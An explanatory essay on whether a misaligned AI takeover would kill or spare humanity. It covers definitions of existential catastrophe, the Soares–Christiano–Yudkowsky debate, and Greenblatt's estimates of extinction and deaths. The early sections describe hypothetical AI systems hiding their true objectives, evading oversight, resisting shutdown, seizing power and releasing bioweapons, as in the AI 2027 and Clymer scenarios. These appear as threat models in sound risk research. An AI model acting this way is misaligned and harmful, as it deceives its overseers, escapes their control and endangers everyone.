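# If a misaligned AI spared humanity: what it would change about risk estimates, priorities and public warnings

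## AI takeover, extinction and disempowerment: the basic terms

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize effectively all power over civilization, against the wishes of the people who built them. Leading AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a human can do. Some researchers expect these to be followed quickly by superintelligence, which is AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including scientific and military ones. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, states that human extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like the current ones. Other researchers who fear a takeover think it might leave some people, perhaps most, alive but with no say over what happens next.

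No takeover has happened, so estimates of how one would go rest far more on argument than on data. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged AI systems at the time unable to cause humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also cited recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

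### What the words mean

A misaligned AI is one whose aims seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Researchers also use the word for small faults, such as a chatbot flattering its users. The sense relevant to takeover, as given in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), covers an AI that optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. Such an AI would have a reason to hide its true objective until humans could no longer interfere. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace dangerous behavior to ordinary causes, such as a badly specified objective or a system that acts unexpectedly in new situations. Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, adds the condition that no other group of humans controls the AI, which excludes cases such as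 a dictator using an obedient AI.

The usual reason for expecting such an AI to attempt a takeover is that power is useful for nearly everything. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, takes power to be roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money or control of energy technology. An AI with almost any ambitious goal would do better with more of both, although Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Humans could also lose control without a takeover in the strict sense, and might end up in the same position as after one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes companies and governments replacing people step by step until human influence no longer matters, a process that could also end in extinction.

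Extinction is the death of every human being, but AI scenarios include cases that this definition doesn't settle. Greenblatt counts an extinction only if the takeover causes it and it is complete within 300 years. A person whom an AI rewires without consent into someone wildly different counts as dead, but a person who agrees to continue as a digital copy of their own brain does not. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live in scattered places under very different conditions, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain both why a disaster would start and why every attempt at survival and adaptation would fail.

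Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their collective future for good. Bales distinguishes three possible meanings of losing power to AI. Under domination, AIs hold illegitimate power over what humans do. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement removes humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilization, and most writing on takeover focuses on it. It can happen without incapacitation. A person could eat well, raise children and enjoy old age in a world where no human choice affects where civilization is heading. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the loss is permanent when there is no longer any realistic way to reverse it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes one route to permanent disempowerment, in which developers keep building more numerous and more capable AIs without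 making much progress on aligning them.

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilization could eventually use, which by most accounts includes a great many galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, every delay in setting out puts a few more distant galaxies out of reach. People in this debate use the idea to estimate what an AI would give up by slowing down to keep people alive, and to describe what humanity would lose even if a takeover killed nobody.

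In everyday talk about AI risk, people often give a p(doom), their probability of an AI catastrophe, without saying which of these outcomes they count. The online essay *Levels of Doom* observes that "doom" tends to be ambiguous between disempowerment and extinction, and that this makes it harder for people to disagree meaningfully. The more careful term is "existential catastrophe", roughly an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies it to permanent disempowerment but acknowledges that one can question whether it fits.

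### Three pictures of a takeover

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, as their best guess at one of many possible futures. In one of its two endings, misaligned American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to build a joint successor that combines their aims. By 2030 its robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean and is spreading factories and solar panels over prairies and icecaps. The remaining humans are in the way, so in mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen slow, quiet biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone carries them, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

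In Clymer's (2025) story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, the death toll is lower but still in the billions. An AI called U3 uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases engineered pathogens that cause society to collapse. It works from hidden industrial bases with the help of human recruits and outpaces the remaining governments. It then confines the few survivors to managed environments.

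In the *AI 2027* scenario, AIs have taken over by 2029 and people are alive but powerless, just before the killing begins. Most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people collect a luxurious basic income. Leaders and managers still go through the motions of their jobs, but the AIs have captured the political institutions, and everyone knows that humans would lose any fight. In the scenario, this is a stage on the way to extinction. If it lasted, it would be permanent disempowerment. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, treats a lasting version as a likely future. People there have whatever quality of life relatively meager resources can provide, while nearly all of the cosmic endowment goes to AIs.

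### Why an AI might spare people, and why it might not

A misaligned AI might spare humanity because doing so would take very few of its resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, so the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very weak motive might then be enough, and the AI may have one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on many minor concerns, including preserving the environment and not killing people they mostly do not care about. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI with messy preferences produced by training would care nothing about the civilization that made it.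 Others might also reward the AI for restraint. Aliens it meets later might give it something in return for finding humans alive, and some theorists think an AI could bargain even with beings it never contacts, with each side acting on a prediction of what the other would do (acausal trade). *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) explores how a much stronger AI might even show restraint out of self-interest, for example when rival AIs compete for what humans produce.

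Those who expect no survivors start from the AI's indifference to people. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI with no concern for people would have uses for everything they depend on. It could use the biosphere and sunlight for energy, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze even if the AI ignored the people on it. Humans could also build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than guarding against that forever. He regards instilling even a little lasting care for humans as almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. People could also die while an AI is taking power. A fairly weak AI might have to kill large numbers of people to win, or carry out threats to make governments back down, and AIs fighting one another might strip resources from humans to keep up.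 Greenblatt adds that failed attempts by other AIs could kill many people before any takeover succeeds, and that an AI might actively want people dead, though this seems unlikely.

### How the debate developed

Soares, who works at MIRI, made his argument in a 2023 online post, which he described as a collection of familiar points. He limited it to an AI truly indifferent to humanity. Christiano's reply, posted as a comment, became the standard statement of the other side. He agreed that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but put the chance of mass death, as distinct from extinction, nearer to 50% than to 99%. He objected that the post dwelt on resources when they hardly mattered. If an AI gains so little by killing people, then even slight preferences for or against them will determine what it does, and Soares had not examined those preferences. Soares answered that he had only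 meant to explain what follows from indifference. He did not rule out that humanity might get a small future on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo, but said that this mattered little to him compared with securing the cosmic endowment.

In September 2024, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to a cruder argument for survival. Some enthusiasts for fast AI development had argued that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compared asking an AI to leave a gap in its solar collectors for that light to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay. Yudkowsky said he was refuting only one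 bad argument, and that an AI that wanted humans alive could keep them alive. Commenters still objected that he had not addressed Christiano's better arguments about whether an AI would want to.

The dispute resumed in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title made the strongest version of the prediction famous and put its accuracy in question. Greenblatt published his notes during that argument. He had first drafted them to persuade someone that the death toll would be higher than they thought, but he also found it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and put the chance of extinction at around 25% if one occurred. Levin later recalled that the notes prompted a lot of discussion that fall. Greenblatt also wrote in them that he thought moderate disagreement about the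 death toll should not much change what anyone does, given typical worldviews.

### What is at stake in the answer

Whether Greenblatt is right about that depends partly on what a person thinks is worth protecting, and two views come up repeatedly. Longtermists think effects on the far future matter most when choosing priorities, since far more people could live in the future than are alive now. For them, the main question about a takeover is who ends up with the cosmic endowment and how they use it. People who hold the person-affecting view judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, here mainly those alive today. They will first want to know whether a takeover would kill those people and, if not, how those people would live afterward.

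The researcher Carl Shulman drew a similar contrast in the thread under Soares's post. He wrote that most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about whether they will control the cosmic endowment. Soares granted that many people profess such preferences, but he guessed that on reflection they would find they had been mistaken.

The possibility that a misaligned AI might spare people raises several questions. The first is whether a comfortable but powerless future is an existential catastrophe. Another is how to interpret a single p(doom), or a survey answer, that may count such a future together with extinction. A third is how urgent the problem remains for someone who cares most about the long-run future, or for someone who cares most about people now living, and how it then ranks against other catastrophes such as pandemics and nuclear war. There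 are also questions about whether public warnings that everyone would die are accurate, and whether they persuade people better than a milder message would. Finally, if people might survive under AI rule, there is the question of whether anyone can do something now to make that life better.

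## Whether permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe

Under the definitions that researchers use most, a future in which humans are comfortable but powerless usually counts as an existential catastrophe. This assumes that the AIs would not make something of great value out of everything they take. If they did, most of the definitions would not apply, and some would not apply even if every human had died.

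### Lost potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the term "existential risk" for threats that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He developed the concept by comparing disasters of different sizes. For one person, a stolen car is endurable, while death and life imprisonment are both terminal, the latter because the prisoner can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. For a whole people, his examples of terminal disasters were genocide and permanent enslavement. An existential catastrophe is a terminal disaster for all of humankind, so from the start the concept included outcomes in which humanity survives without freedom.

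Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four types. In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, a condition in which people have far outgrown present human limits. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives, but only in an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization changes gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of both a bang, if its goals lead it to annihilate humankind, and a shriek, if it takes over and carries out its faulty goals.

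The definition people now quote most often came later, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defined an existential risk as a threat that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that it will suffer the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of developing in a desirable way. He also replaced the four types with new ones based on technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way (flawed realization), or reach it in good order and then lose its prospects (subsequent ruination). A future is dismally flawed if it achieves only a small part of the value that was possible, and irremediably flawed if nobody can feasibly put it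 right.

Disempowerment by AI fits best under flawed realization, because the AIs would probably reach technological maturity themselves. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including anything capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, so capable AIs would qualify. He also noted that extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, whereas calling a future flawed requires a value judgment. Two people who expect the same AI-run future can therefore disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe without either being wrong about the facts.

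The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord lists three bad futures that humanity might get locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". A pleasant life under AI rule does not sound like any of these, but Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which Ord allows for a much milder case. If humanity could become far more than it is now, merely locking in the present state would be a catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time but may lose a great deal in the long run. Ord leaves vague how much potential must be lost, requiring only that "the greater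 part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

### Lost expected value

Because "potential" is hard to pin down, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, but if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. Under their definition, the takeover counts as soon as it happens. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe, and if humanity escapes, that is what they call an existential eucatastrophe, a very large gain in expected value.

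Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) surveys the range of definitions, beginning with the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, so only premature extinction can be the concern. The definition also attaches too much importance to species, since replacing humanity with other beings of the same intelligence and capacity for feeling need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view. Her improved version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The choice between the two definitions determines whether AIs can be humanity's heirs. Greaves rejects both as too narrow, because they leave out permanent dictatorship and other outcomes that seem about as bad as extinction.

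She therefore uses extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is nearly as bad or worse. This works only for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some person-affecting views leave that unclear, as do views that weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness. Their supporters may still dread a permanent dictatorship, but would need another benchmark to count it as an existential catastrophe.

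A definition of existential catastrophe can count either the value an event actually destroys or the value one should expect it to destroy. Suppose AIs take over and humans, against all odds, regain control a century later. If only actual losses matter, the takeover may never have been an existential catastrophe, and nobody living through it could have known. Counting actual losses also has the strange implication that a seemingly harmless act could be an existential catastrophe. Helping someone across a road, for example, might change which people are later born and so lead to a tyranny a hundred years later. Counting expected losses avoids both problems, because it classifies the takeover as an existential catastrophe but not the help.

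Greaves thinks that "potential", properly understood, comes to the same thing as expected value. If potential meant the best future that is still possible, hardly anything could destroy it, since a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves the best future possible. If it meant the value to expect from humanity always acting as well as it could, catastrophes that happen because people choose badly would drop out. Her preferred definition is an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Let N be the expected value of the future now, C its expected value if the event happens, and X its expected value if humanity went extinct at once without pain. The event is an existential catastrophe if the loss is permanent and

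N − C > α × (N − X)

where α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The condition of permanence excludes a case in which a sadist creates a vast number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. That could lower expected value as much as extinction would, but it is unlike the dangers that people in this field have in mind.

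The last choice is which probabilities to use, and it matters when nobody notices a takeover. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI technology has secretly made permanent while most people still hope to overthrow it. When they learn the truth, they expect a much worse future. On a definition that uses ordinary conditional probability, the discovery itself would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by using counterfactual imaging, which considers what an event would cause but not what it would reveal. The catastrophe is then the takeover, even if people go on believing for centuries that they are in charge.

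### Five cases

If an AI kills everyone and then does nothing of value, that is an existential catastrophe under all of the definitions. The five futures below, versions of which appear throughout the debate, count as existential catastrophes under some definitions but not others.

| Case | The human species dies out | All Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life dies out | Loss of potential | Loss of expected value |
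|---|---|---|---|---|
| People keep the solar system and AIs take the reachable galaxies | No | No | Yes, unless the AIs use the galaxies well | Yes, unless the AIs use the galaxies well |
| People live comfortably under AI custodians they cannot remove | No | No | Yes, if the custodians waste or block most of what was possible | Yes, if the custodians waste or block most of what was expected |
| All humans die, but AI successors lead valuable lives | Yes | No | Usually no | No |
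| Humanity willingly hands over to AIs that share its values | No | No | No, unless the choice was a mistake | No, unless the choice was a mistake |
| Humanity achieves 1% of its potential | No | No | Probably yes | Depends on what people could expect before |

Humanity could still have an enormous future if it kept only the solar system. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ more human lives if a billion people lived on it at a time for a billion years, which comes to 10¹⁸ years of life. But his low estimate for biological humans across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years, or ten quadrillion times as much. Even with the rest of the solar system, humanity's share would be a tiny fraction of that. If the AIs fill the other galaxies with something worthless, the outcome is an existential catastrophe on every definition except the two based on extinction, but it probably isn't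 one if they fill them with flourishing minds.

Whether the custodians count as a catastrophe depends first on what they allow. If they keep people as they are now forever, the result is a crunch in Bostrom's older scheme. If they let people develop and also manage the rest of the universe well, the future could be close to the best possible, and neither lost potential nor lost expected value would apply. It doesn't matter in itself that nobody can remove them. Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, list permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome in its own right, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, even if people survive and prosper, so on their account the custodians are a catastrophe however well they govern.

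Under some accounts of existential catastrophe, an event that killed all eight billion people might not count as one. Ord, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, extends "humanity" to any new moral agents that people create, so suitable AI successors could carry on its potential. For Bostrom, it would matter whether these successors were conscious, because a rich civilization of unconscious machines would in a relevant sense be uninhabited. On Greaves's account, even AIs that feel nothing could take over and let humanity die out without causing an existential catastrophe, provided they went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives.

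There are ways to resist this conclusion. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) keeps "humanity" as its subject instead of all intelligent life, for the practical reason that most writing about AI risk is about humans. Bostrom also considered the idea that a desirable posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people alive now. On that view, killing them would be a catastrophe whatever came afterward. But so would a smooth transition eighty years from now, after almost everyone alive today had died of other causes. Bostrom left the matter open.

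Human consent would not settle whether disempowerment is a catastrophe. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants, and points out that people could all agree on one that later proves dismal. Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia", which Convergence Analysis quotes, include people deliberately replacing themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realizing how much less valuable the machines are. On these views, a willing handover is not a catastrophe if the AIs share humanity's values and those values are sound. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating power is not in itself disempowerment, because people may keep the right to change their minds. An irreversible handover would seem to meet their definition of disempowerment, even if people had gladly agreed to it.

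Ord's and Greaves's approaches can disagree about a future in which humanity achieves 1% of its potential. Ord's approach compares it with the best possible future, and 99% is missing, which looks like "very little remains". Greaves's expected-value definition compares it with what humanity could expect beforehand. Suppose the best future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and an AI takeover would leave humanity with 1. If someone thought the best future and the takeover equally likely, the expected value was 50.5, and the takeover destroys 98% of it. If they gave the best future a 5% chance and the takeover 95%, the expected value was 5.95 and the loss is 83%, which is enough if the threshold α is 50% but not if it is 90%. If they gave the best future only a 1% chance, the loss is just under half and passes neither threshold. Greaves notes that an outcome which is already nearly certain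 is close to being the status quo, and so does not count as a catastrophe. An AI takeover might therefore not be an existential catastrophe for someone who is pessimistic enough, which seems a good reason to be careful with this definition in a debate where some people think disempowerment very likely.

### The argument for counting disempowerment

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* treats the danger as the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, whether power goes to one AI or to many competing ones. It compares humans in that situation to chimpanzees, which have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it. Calling this an existential catastrophe requires accepting that humanity's potential is what matters, that humans must be in control to realize it, and that the loss is permanent.

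Many people would reject the claim about potential because they judge the future by comparison with the present. By that standard, being killed is a horror, while failing to gain other galaxies is only a disappointment. A civilization that found space travel too expensive and flourished at home would hardly seem doomed. Ord's uneducated child is one answer to this, since a person can suffer a grave loss without becoming worse off than before. Bostrom offers another that even someone concerned only with particular people might accept. With mature technology, a person could live for as long as their resources lasted, so whoever takes the resources also takes years of life. He also cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. Losing control would curtail that project, and this would matter even without a utilitarian calculation.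 These arguments show that people can have reason to worry about lost potential without counting hypothetical lives, though not that potential matters more than survival.

The claim about control is the weakest of the three. The AI successors in the third case realize a great deal of value with no humans present, and some people think AIs would look after the cosmic endowment better than humans would. An AI that leaves people a solar system also seems to care about them a little, which might mean that it would do broadly good things elsewhere. But sparing people would take so few resources that an AI could do it with only the faintest concern for them, and it may use everything else for aims that humans would find worthless. Bostrom makes a more cautious case for control, without mentioning takeover. People do not yet know what the best future would be, so it is valuable to keep the ability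 to find out and change course. Permanently disempowered humans would lose that ability, even if the AIs turned out to have chosen well.

Nobody could be sure on the day of a takeover that it would be permanent. The expected-value definition works better than the others under this uncertainty, because a small chance of recovery reduces the expected loss only slightly, but we would still need to estimate that chance. If people under AI rule kept real means of regaining influence, they would not be permanently disempowered, and calling their situation an existential catastrophe would assume that they will never recover it.

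### "Existential" in plain English

Another objection is to the word "existential", which in ordinary English describes a threat to something's existence. A war is existential for a country if it might destroy the country, and a politician who used the word for a war that might only limit future growth would seem to be deceiving people. On this view, a category that includes both the killing of everyone alive and the loss of galaxies that nobody has ever visited is bound to mislead, because listeners will assume it means the first and may not learn that it includes the second unless they ask.

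Greaves has some sympathy with this. She would prefer a different term for the broader concept and keeps "existential" only for continuity, although she suggests the word could refer to humanity's flourishing future ceasing to exist. Defenders of the category reply that total utilitarians, who rank futures by the sum of well-being in them, need some word for outcomes in which humanity loses nearly everything it could have had. That is a reason to have the concept, but it doesn't justify the name. Researchers have made matters worse by using the term inconsistently. Convergence Analysis found people saying "existential risk" when they meant extinction, and using it for the catastrophe as well as the chance of one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who wanted a broader definition than extinction, still advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever they mean that, since everyone will understand it.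 This seems clearly right for public discussion, and "AI takeover" or "permanent disempowerment" would be similarly clear for the other outcomes.

### What a low p(doom) can hide

The online writer Vladimir Nesov argued in 2025 that these ambiguities conceal very large disagreements about AI. Many people use "doom" only for extreme outcomes, and would not apply it to a future in which humanity keeps the solar system but loses the other 4 billion or so galaxies it could have reached. Nesov thinks that future clearly meets Bostrom's definition. By his reading, a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe. For example, someone might expect extinction with 20% probability, a future confined to the solar system with 75%, and a future that humans control with 5%. They could truthfully report a p(doom) of 20%, and their audience could assume that the other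 80% covered only good outcomes.

Nesov gave the example of Ben Mann of Anthropic, who had put existential risk at 0–10% in an interview. Nesov thought this was a fairly unusual claim if Mann was using Bostrom's definition and not talking about extinction alone. The opposite confusion can arise when someone announces a very high p(doom) but privately puts the chance of extinction at only about 50%. Nesov proposed dropping the word "doom" and having people state their probability of permanent disempowerment separately.

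One commenter objected that an AI was incredibly unlikely to seize most of the universe and yet respect humanity's boundaries, so there was little point in having a word for the result. Nesov answered that people with different forecasts need words that mean the same thing to all of them. That seems correct, since otherwise a forecaster's choice of words would already contain the forecast. Another commenter made the better objection that AIs are Earth-originating intelligent life too, so leaving humans the solar system need not be an existential catastrophe. Nesov's 90–98% therefore depends on the AIs making poor use of what they take, and a forecaster who expects them to use it well could consistently give a much lower number.

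Commenters also disagreed about how much must be lost for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. One percent of the reachable galaxies is about 40 million of them, and a civilization that filled them with good lives would be better than almost anything people now hope for. One commenter therefore reserved the term for losses above roughly 99.999%, and suggested instead a fixed standard of a future worth no more than a thousand times the happiest billion human lives of 2024. Others read "doom" as a synonym for existential catastrophe caused by AI, or thought it could include a disaster that killed a tenth of the population, in which case p(doom) might be higher than the probability of existential catastrophe. Nesov conceded that hardly anyone means to include slight disempowerment. The rest of the exchange supported the main complaint, since people who had thought about the subject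 for years could not agree on what the word covered. Only polling could show which meaning is most common.

### Which disagreements are about words

Both sides can test whether their disagreement is verbal by listing the possible futures with a probability for each. Suppose two people agree on 20% for extinction, 75% for humans being left a solar system of their own and 5% for human control, but one reports a p(doom) of 20% and the other reports 95%. Their disagreement is verbal, and comparing lists resolves it. Disputes about whether "existential" is a suitable word and whether the threshold should be 50%, 90% or 99.999% are verbal too. Whether a takeover that humans later reverse was a catastrophe or a near miss is also largely a verbal question, because everyone involved would have wanted to prevent it.

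Other disagreements would remain after the comparison. People who accept the same list may still differ over whether losing the galaxies is anywhere near as bad as everyone dying, whether good lives for AIs could make up for the deaths of humans, and whether control over the future matters apart from what people would do with it. These are disagreements about value, and changing the definition only changes the form they take. Greaves observes that people with different values can agree on which events are existential catastrophes and argue about how bad those are, or agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and argue about which events count. A definition also can't settle the factual questions of whether AIs would do anything worthwhile with the galaxies and whether people could ever take back control.

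## Breaking a single risk estimate into takeover, deaths and extinction

A single p(doom) usually combines a guess about whether AIs will take over with a guess about what would then happen to people. The expectation of being spared affects only what happens after a takeover. One person can think a takeover very likely and expect most people to live through it, while another thinks it unlikely but sure to kill everyone. Comparing their views means separating the factors:

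P(extinction by takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover)

Expected deaths follow the same pattern, with the average share of people killed in place of the probability of extinction:

Expected share killed = P(takeover) × average share killed given takeover

The expected share of humanity killed in a takeover covers both takeovers that kill everyone and those that leave survivors. If E is the probability of extinction given takeover, and s is the average share killed when someone survives, the expected share is E + (1 − E) × s. It is therefore never lower than E, and it can be much higher. If an AI that took over were certain to kill 90% of humanity and protect the rest, the expected share killed would be 90%, even though the probability of extinction would be zero.

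The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, used an expected-value calculation to explain why mathematicians might work on AI safety. If they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Gowers counted only extinction, in which everyone dies. If the same work cut the probability of takeover by 0.1 percentage points, and an average takeover killed half of humanity, it would save about four million lives in expectation.

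Evidence about one factor may say little about the other. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated starting probabilities from sets of events that an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction might plausibly resemble. The expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the probability of human extinction, with existential risk in between. The exercise was rough and required many judgment calls, but it suggests that a high probability of takeover need not mean an equally high probability of extinction.

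### Greenblatt's three routes to death

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tries to estimate what happens after a takeover. Like Soares, he assumes that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone. He separates deaths caused by the AIs' industrial expansion, by an active wish to kill people, and by the takeover itself. Greenblatt called the notes "pretty low-effort", and every number in them is a guess. They are useful mainly because a reader who disagrees with one guess can replace it and see how much the answer changes.

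Industrial expansion contributes most of the risk. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares slightly about them or because someone else would reward it for doing so. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be so impatient that avoiding a month's delay matters more to it than keeping people alive. Several AIs might be in an industrial race in which none can slow down without falling behind. Or the AI might never get around to it, much as human organizations are bad at small, easy tasks unrelated to their other work. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which Greenblatt rounds to a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

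He sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would probably overcome those obstacles, so he reduces the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs may also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points to expected deaths. Cases where a large fraction of people die, but not all, add about 7, and milder cases another 7, for a total of around 30%.

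Active motives to kill add less to the risk. Greenblatt gives them an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it might acquire strange and specific preferences about them. Greenblatt doubts this, because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them.

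The takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. An AI with only partial control might exterminate people to protect its position, or it might avoid killing because it still needed human allies. Assuming that the AI's expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover kills 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He explained in the comments that he did not go higher because human coups tend to kill a small share of the population, and the plotters often do best by keeping them bloodless. Several commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI would not need any.

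Adding the three chances of extinction (15%, 4% and 5%) gives 24%. Treating them as independent gives a little less:

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

Greenblatt's total is "~25%". In the other 75% of takeovers he estimates that around 35% of people die from all causes together, so expected deaths are:

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

or about half of everyone alive. He does not derive the 35%, but his other figures come close to it. In takeovers with survivors, they imply that expansion kills about 16% of people, the takeover 21% and active motives perhaps 3%, which leaves a person with a 64% chance of living through all of them. The 35% is an average over very different outcomes, some with hardly any deaths and some in which most people die, so it is not a prediction that a typical takeover would kill a third of humanity.

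### What counts as dead, and by when

These percentages depend on unusual definitions. If an AI scans someone's brain and makes a digital copy without their consent, Greenblatt counts the person as dead unless they would be fine with it on reflection. He also counts them as dead if the AI stores the copy and never runs it. His 300-year limit for extinction applies to deaths in this sense. He doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans. His definition of takeover leaves out AIs that acquire their power from humans through deals they largely keep.

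In a long exchange about the uploading rule under the notes, one commenter thought that an AI with some reason to preserve people would probably store or upload them, because copies take fewer resources to keep and are easier to trade to aliens with varied tastes. Greenblatt replied that keeping people physically alive takes few extra resources, because the AI's main sacrifice either way is a short delay while it moves people into shelters or scans them. Giving them a whole star later would be a negligible loss. He therefore expects the rule to matter in few cases, and said that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would not change his numbers much.

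How uploads are counted would make a big difference to someone who expects uploading to be common. Suppose that in half of the takeovers with survivors, the AI uploads all of them without asking and they later accept it. Under Greenblatt's rule they count as alive, and the estimates remain 25% for extinction and 50% for expected deaths. If every upload without consent counts as a death, the estimates rise to roughly 62% and 75%.

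The 300-year window matters when humanity declines slowly. If an AI kept a few thousand people in a reserve and the last of them died after 400 years, Greenblatt would not count it as extinction. Without a time limit he would, and his 25% would rise by the probability of such cases. A ten-year limit would lower it by excluding slower extinctions. The notes set no window for expected deaths. Most people now alive might die of old age within 300 years anyway, so the 50% makes sense only as a count of deaths that the takeover causes.

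### Replacing one guess at a time

Readers most disputed the 85% chance that an AI would have a small motive to keep people alive. One commenter agreed with the general flow of the argument but would not go above 10–15% for an AI caring "even a little bit". The commenter attributed about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to bargains with humans who had solved alignment in other branches of a quantum multiverse, and most of the rest, 5–10%, to possible trade with aliens.

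The commenter did not work out a death toll, but Greenblatt's premise implies one. If AIs without a motive kill everyone, expansion alone causes extinction in 85–90% of takeovers. With the other two routes unchanged, the total is 86–91%, and expected deaths are above 90%. Changing this one input more than triples the probability of extinction.

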